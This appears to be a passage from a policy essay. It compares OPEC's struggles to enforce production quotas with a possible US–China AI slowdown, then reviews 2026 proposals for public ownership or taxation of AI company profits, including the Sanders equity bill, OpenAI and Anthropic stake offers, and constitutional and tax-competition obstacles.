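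He concluded that OPEC rarely, if ever, constrains its members. In his view, they stay because people believe the group is powerful, which brings them prestige and diplomatic attention. He found that membership was associated with hosting diplomats from about nine more countries.

### Saudi Arabia and the case for some restraint

Saudi Arabia has at times influenced the oil market. It cut production sharply in the early 1980s, flooded the market in 1986, and replaced much of the oil lost when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Colgan accepts that Saudi Arabia may hold back production to influence prices, though his statistical evidence for this was weak. But these examples show only what one very large producer can do in its own interest, not whether the quotas restrain the others.

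Even Saudi Arabia cannot control producers outside OPEC. In November 2014 OPEC decided not to cut production, although prices were falling. According to *The Death of OPEC?* (2017), Saudi Arabia was betting that American shale producers could not cope with much cheaper oil. Many went bankrupt, but the industry cut its costs and later set new production records.

Research on individual oil fields suggests that OPEC played a larger role. John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker studied production at 13,248 fields from 1970 to 2014. Site Selection's *Cause and Cartel Effect* reports that they found OPEC pushed production towards more expensive fields. If producers had used the cheapest oil first, the Gulf states would have pumped much more. The Gulf states might have held back for their own reasons, so this does not necessarily contradict Colgan. The study is good evidence that some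 members restrained production, but weaker evidence that OPEC's agreements made them do so.

Colgan's data on quotas also end in 2009. In 2016 OPEC formed a wider group, OPEC+, with Russia and other producers. When demand collapsed during the pandemic in the spring of 2020, OPEC+ agreed to cut production by 9.7 million barrels a day, and production did fall. But the cut followed a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia and came when oil storage was running out, so members gave up less than the figure suggests.

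### The United Arab Emirates walks out

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026 because of their quotas, the clearest recent sign that quotas can hold a member back. After heavy investment, the UAE could produce 4.85 million barrels a day by April, but its quota was only 3.4 million (The National's *No more quotas* (2026)). In February it exceeded its target by just 18,000 barrels a day, according to OPEC figures carried in TASS's *Eight OPEC+ states’ output 189,000 bpd above target in February* (2026). It was therefore producing well over a million barrels a day less than it could.

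The UAE could leave OPEC without causing an immediate fall in oil prices because the war with Iran had already closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most Gulf oil. Wood Mackenzie called the departure the most significant fracture in OPEC's history, according to Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026). Members that keep to their quotas while others exceed theirs have a good reason to leave.

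OPEC+ asks members that have produced too much to compensate by producing less later. Under the plan reported in Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026), Kazakhstan was to produce 569,000 barrels a day below its normal quota in February. It exceeded that reduced target by 522,000 barrels a day, making less than a tenth of the promised cut. OPEC+ cannot fine members for missing these targets. Kazakhstan's government has said it cannot order cuts at its largest fields, which foreign companies operate.

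The war makes recent compliance figures hard to interpret, because they don't show whether a country is unable to export its oil or chooses not to. In April, OPEC+ countries with targets produced 9.9 million barrels a day less than planned, mainly because of the fighting (TASS's *OPEC+ countries’ output down 1.63 mbd in April* (2026)).

The remaining members also disagree about how to set future quotas. They plan to base quotas on how much each country could produce, which rewards a government for building capacity that it then promises not to use. In November 2026 they postponed the decision, citing uncertainty over the wars in Iran and Ukraine (Al-Monitor, *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*, 2026). The new date is June 2027 (Waters, *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*).

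A limit on AI could create the same incentive. If each country's permitted amount of computation depended on the data centres it already had, governments would have a reason to build as many as possible before signing.

### What a joint AI slowdown resembles

A joint slowdown of AI is more like OPEC's quotas than its tax rises, because the United States or China could gain by secretly continuing while the other held back. Neither would get a benefit from the slowdown as immediate as the extra 30 cents a barrel that oil-producing governments got from the tax rises.

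OPEC's experience also suggests that monitoring alone is not enough to make members comply. Oil production is fairly easy to estimate from tanker movements and trade records, and OPEC has long published estimates from independent sources. Members exceeded their quotas anyway, because cheating usually had few consequences for them. An AI agreement would therefore need inspectors and penalties strong enough to deter cheating.

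An AI agreement might be easier to keep than an oil agreement for two reasons. First, a government that races to build dangerous AI increases its own risk of a disaster, while a country that pumps too much oil does not. Second, an AI agreement might involve fewer countries, which would give each less to gain by cheating. In the invented example, a country with a tenth of the group's output barely affected the price when it cheated. If two countries each had half the output, one that cheated would push the price down to $55 and lose as much from the lower price as it gained from the extra sales.

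AI is harder to coordinate than oil in another respect. OPEC members can respond to cheating by pumping more oil themselves, but a similar threat would not deter a government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance.

OPEC's tax rises were also popular at home because the companies were mostly foreign. American and Chinese leaders would lack this advantage, since they would be restraining companies that employ their own citizens and that they see as a source of national strength. Taking over the labs would not remove this problem. By 1982 most OPEC governments owned their oil industries and could order production cuts directly, but many still chose to sell more than they had promised.

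## Whether governments can take a public share of AI profits

A government can take a share of its own companies' profits without waiting for other governments to do the same. In 2026 American politicians and AI companies suggested several ways of doing this, from a tax on data centres' electricity to public ownership of half of every large AI company. By early December Congress had passed none of them, and the US government owned no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

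### The main proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced the most ambitious proposal on 18 June. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would give the Treasury 100 million new ones, halving its existing owners' stake. Whenever the company later issued shares to staff or investors, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number.

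The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10^25 operations to train, about half as many as GPT-4 needed. Google and other companies with mixed businesses would have only 90 days to separate their AI work from the rest. The telephone company AT&T needed almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

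A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose directors. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that companies built AI from other people's books, code and conversations without paying for them, so the public should own part of the result.

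Some companies also favour a public fund. OpenAI had already proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) recounts reports from July that Sam Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI and had suggested that other leading companies contribute similar stakes. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke name the other companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and value 5% of all six at about $800 billion.

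Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be making such offers to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that owned part of a lab would be reluctant to let it fail.

Other proposals rely on ordinary taxes. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), by the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, mentions a "token tax" on the units of text that models process and Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use.

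| Proposal | Terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill | Half of each large AI company, in new shares | No vote; lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 |
| Altman's offer | About 5% of OpenAI and of other leading companies | No agreement announced |
| Anthropic's own fund | 5% of its shares, in a fund that the company owns | Announced in October, subject to shareholders' approval |
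| Federal stake in Nvidia | Size not stated | Trump has raised it privately |
| Energy or token tax | A charge on electricity or on use of the models | Not law |

Anthropic's fund would not be a government stake. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit*, the fund could give to charities or directly to groups of people, and the board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. Investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion in November, at which price 5% would be worth $100 billion. Anthropic has not yet explained who will decide how to spend the money.

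### Intel and the administration's position

The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It paid $8.9 billion, including $5.7 billion that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories (IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026)). The rest came from a programme called Secure Enclave. By April 2026 the shares were worth $36 billion, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. The gain is about $80 for each American, though nobody receives it unless the government sells shares or Intel pays dividends.

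This deal would be difficult to repeat with Nvidia, which has no comparable grants for the government to convert into shares. At a valuation of $5 trillion, a 5% stake in Nvidia would cost $250 billion. By comparison, 30 federal deals since January 2025 total $27 billion, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026).

The legal basis for these deals is also uncertain. *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the CHIPS Act does not expressly let the Commerce Department take shares in companies it funds. Cato counts 41 companies in which the administration has acquired stakes. Its analyst Tad DeHaven told CBS News that officials had built this portfolio without legislation (*The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Trump called for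 a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but none exists.

President Donald Trump likes the idea of public ownership of AI shares but has not adopted a plan. In June he spoke of a "partnership with the American public", and Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to cash payments (Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*). Pre-distribution means giving people assets before the gains arrive instead of taxing the gains afterwards. When TIME later asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

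On 23 November Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but did not want to be sued. A week later Semafor reported that he had raised the idea in private. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected, according to *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026).

Sanders's bill had only one sponsor when BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, recorded its referral to the Senate Finance Committee. He could reintroduce it in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control, but Trump could veto it. DeHaven expects Democrats to investigate the existing stakes, but some may want to keep them. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are considering how to use such holdings for their own goals.

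### What each American would receive

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round, so a 5% stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. If the government spent 4% of that each year, it would have $1.7 billion to spend, or about $5 for each of 340 million Americans. The table repeats this calculation for larger stakes, using the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was seeking funding in the autumn and Anthropic's $2 trillion value after its listing.

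| Public stake | Value | 4% a year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $2.8 billion | $8 |
| 5% of the six companies in Altman's plan | $800 billion | $32 billion | $94 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.7 trillion | $68 billion | $200 |
| Half of all large AI companies | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $824 |

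*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion. If it paid out 5% a year, as Sanders proposes, it would distribute $350 billion annually, or $1,029 per person. But the estimate assumes that share prices would stay the same. Investors who expected to lose half of their holdings would probably pay less for the shares, so the public's half would be worth less than $7 trillion.

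It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies do not usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money. Under the Senate bill, however, the yearly payment must not require a sale. Half of any dividends would go to private investors, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to cover the payment, more than twice what American companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. If dividends fell short, Congress would have to borrow the money or pay out less.

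Hill and Menke work through a plan in which the government does sell the shares. If it sold a tenth of an $800 billion stake each year while share prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years. That is roughly $410 a year for each American, but the fund would be empty at the end of the ten years.

A small public stake would bring in much less than company tax does. The federal government already takes $21 of every $100 of profit in company tax. A 5% stake would entitle it to $3.95 of the remaining $79, the same amount it would get by raising the company tax rate from 21% to about 25%. A half stake would bring the government's total share to 60.5%, still less than the 78% that Norway takes from oil profits. But Norway helps to pay for new oil fields and bears part of the losses, whereas under the Senate bill the government would get half of each company without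 paying for it.

Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose work inspired the bill, note that taking shares has one advantage over a profits tax because a company could no longer report large profits to shareholders and none to the tax office. A token tax would also be hard to avoid but, like an oil royalty, it ignores costs. If a lab had sales of $50 billion and costs of $60 billion, a profits tax would take nothing, while a 3% tax on sales would take $1.5 billion and increase the lab's loss.

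### How far AI resembles oil

Norway and Alaska could demand a large share partly because they owned the oil and it could not be moved. DeHaven makes the ownership point in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Senator Sanders answers that AI's raw material is humanity's accumulated knowledge. That is a reasonable basis for some public claim, but a weak one for a fund that pays only Americans, since people all over the world wrote the books and code used to train AI.

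A lab's most valuable assets can also cross borders. Someone can copy a model's weights to another country within hours, and researchers can take jobs abroad. Analysts quoted by The Center Square warned that the levy would push companies offshore. To prevent this, the bill would still treat a company as American after it moves if its old shareholders own most of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business remain in the United States. Those rules might keep OpenAI in the United States, but they would do less to stop researchers from leaving to start a new lab in London or Toronto.

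Data centres are more like oil platforms, because a company cannot move one after spending billions of dollars on it. Raymond Vernon's thesis of the obsolescing bargain suggests that a government could then demand better terms. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, while an oil field can produce for decades. A lab must therefore keep making large investments, and it can threaten to make the next one elsewhere. For now the threat is limited, since most of the world's largest AI supercomputers are in the United States and other countries would need years to build as much capacity.

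A government that took a half share now would also be setting its terms before anyone knew how much profit there was to share. Norway, by contrast, raised its share after companies had found a huge oil field and the price of oil had quadrupled. AI companies' valuations depend largely on expected future profits, and Schena describes the companies as "cash-hungry, with uncertain prospects".

Given this uncertainty, a free stake is less risky for the public than a purchased one, because the public gains if profits arrive and has invested nothing if they do not. Senator Sanders's office says companies would bear any losses. But if the fund fell by half, the yearly payment would fall from about $1,000 to $500, and families who relied on it would suffer.

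An AI levy would also lack the popular appeal of taxing foreign oil companies, because the labs are American and many voters own shares in the larger technology companies through their pensions. Even so, about seven in ten people in a June 2026 survey cited by Schena thought AI companies should transfer half their stock to a public fund. Opposition is more likely to come from investors and from officials who fear a levy would help China catch up.

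### Whether ownership helps a government to steer

Owning shares gives a government votes and information. Under the Senate bill, the fund would receive the same mix of share classes as existing owners, so it would have half the votes even in a company whose founder controls it through shares with extra votes. That is enough to block a resolution but not to pass one alone. The fund's directors would see internal plans and safety reports, and could put public safety ahead of profit without breaching their duties to other shareholders. A 5% stake would give the government much less influence. The US government owns about 10% of Intel but has no seat on its board.

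Senator Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down. A lab that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and an owner with half the votes at every lab could in theory solve this by slowing them all together. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. A vote to delay new models at both OpenAI and Anthropic would probably break that rule. The rule protects competition, but it removes one of the best reasons to use ownership to control the pace of AI.

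Nathan Sanders and Schneier think ownership would make the government regulate less. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's stake would double too, so the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible. They argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. The United States already has a similar conflict over chip exports to China, because it takes a share of the proceeds from sales that it may have security reasons to refuse.

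The two writers would rather tax AI companies and regulate them separately. That reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because a government that taxed energy or tokens would also collect more when people used more AI. Shares create a further problem by tying the government to particular companies. DeHaven compares such a government to a referee with a stake in the teams. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of a new rival, it would have a reason to write safety rules that only OpenAI could afford to follow.

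Their other suggestion is a "public option", in which governments build their own models to compete with private ones. Switzerland has done this with Apertus, which its public institutions trained on licensed data. They concede that Apertus does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it puts little pressure on those companies.

Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, believes control is the main reason for the state to hold shares. He argues that control requires a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. A golden share need not carry a right to profits, so the government could hold a veto without profiting from faster growth, and could use it, for example, to block the release of a model that had failed a safety test.

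But a president could also use the veto to punish a company he disliked, so it would need the same legal safeguards as any other power to block models. Avi-Yonah also warns that voters might blame a government that owned part of a lab for any harm the lab's models caused. That could make officials more careful about safety, or more inclined to play down accidents.

### The Fifth Amendment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. Investors could argue that a levy payable only in shares, and equal to half the company, is more like that requirement than like a tax. The government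 would reply that no investor has to give up a share, because the company would issue new ones.

The outcome in court is uncertain. If a court ordered full compensation, the government would owe investors about as much as the shares were worth, so the fund would bring the public no net gain.

The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states in proportion to their population. A tax on property may count as direct. The bill calls its levy an excise on AI activity, probably to avoid this rule, but a court would consider what the levy does as well as its name.

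A voluntary transfer, such as the one Altman has discussed, would avoid most of these problems as long as officials did not force companies to make it. Cato's account of the battery startup Pure Lithium describes this kind of pressure. Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had pressed the company to give the government 51% of its shares. The company offered 9.9% and then turned the deal down. An AI lab that depended on the government for export licences might find it harder to refuse. Taxes on energy or tokens would have a firmer legal basis.

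### Tax competition and the global minimum tax

If one host government demands a large share, another can try to attract that country's companies by asking for less. The closest test of whether governments can stop this is the global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on in October 2021. It sets a minimum tax rate of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies in each country where they operate.

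Suppose a company makes $1 billion in profit in a country that taxes profits at 5%. The agreement sets a minimum of 15%, so the company's home government can collect the other 10%, or $100 million. If it doesn't, other countries where the company does business can, so the agreement works even if some governments stay out. The company therefore saves no tax by moving its profits to the low-tax country, and that country has little reason not to charge 15% itself.

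The agreement did not work against the United States. The Biden administration had helped negotiate it, but Congress never put it into law, and in January 2025 Trump declared that it had no force there. Republicans in Congress then proposed extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. They dropped the proposal in June 2025, after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies. In January 2026 the wider group of countries accepted an exemption, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. A country can still charge American companies 15% on profits they earn on its territory, but if it charges less, other governments can no longer collect the difference.

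Governments can agree on a common minimum tax, but the United States, which hosts most of the leading AI companies, was strong enough to win special treatment. A similar agreement on AI profits would face the same pressure. It would also raise little money while the labs were making losses, and governments could still compete for them by offering subsidies or cheap land and electricity.

Countries that use AI but host no lab have even less to bargain with. The same negotiations produced a plan to let countries tax some of the profits that the largest companies make from local customers. The plan could not take effect without the United States, which never ratified it. Some governments tax the revenue of digital companies directly, but Canada withdrew its tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

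The Senate bill would give these countries nothing. If the fund's $350 billion a year were split equally among all 8.2 billion people in the world, each would receive about $43 instead of the $1,029 promised to Americans. Few American politicians would vote for a worldwide split, although the senator's argument about humanity's shared knowledge seems to support one.

A country without an AI lab can still buy shares in other countries' AI companies. Norway's oil fund already owns part of Nvidia, and since Anthropic's listing, investors can buy its shares too. Schena reports that Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun to include AI-focused funds in their plans. Buying shares requires no agreement with a host government, but share prices already reflect high hopes for future profits, and the poorest countries have little money to invest.
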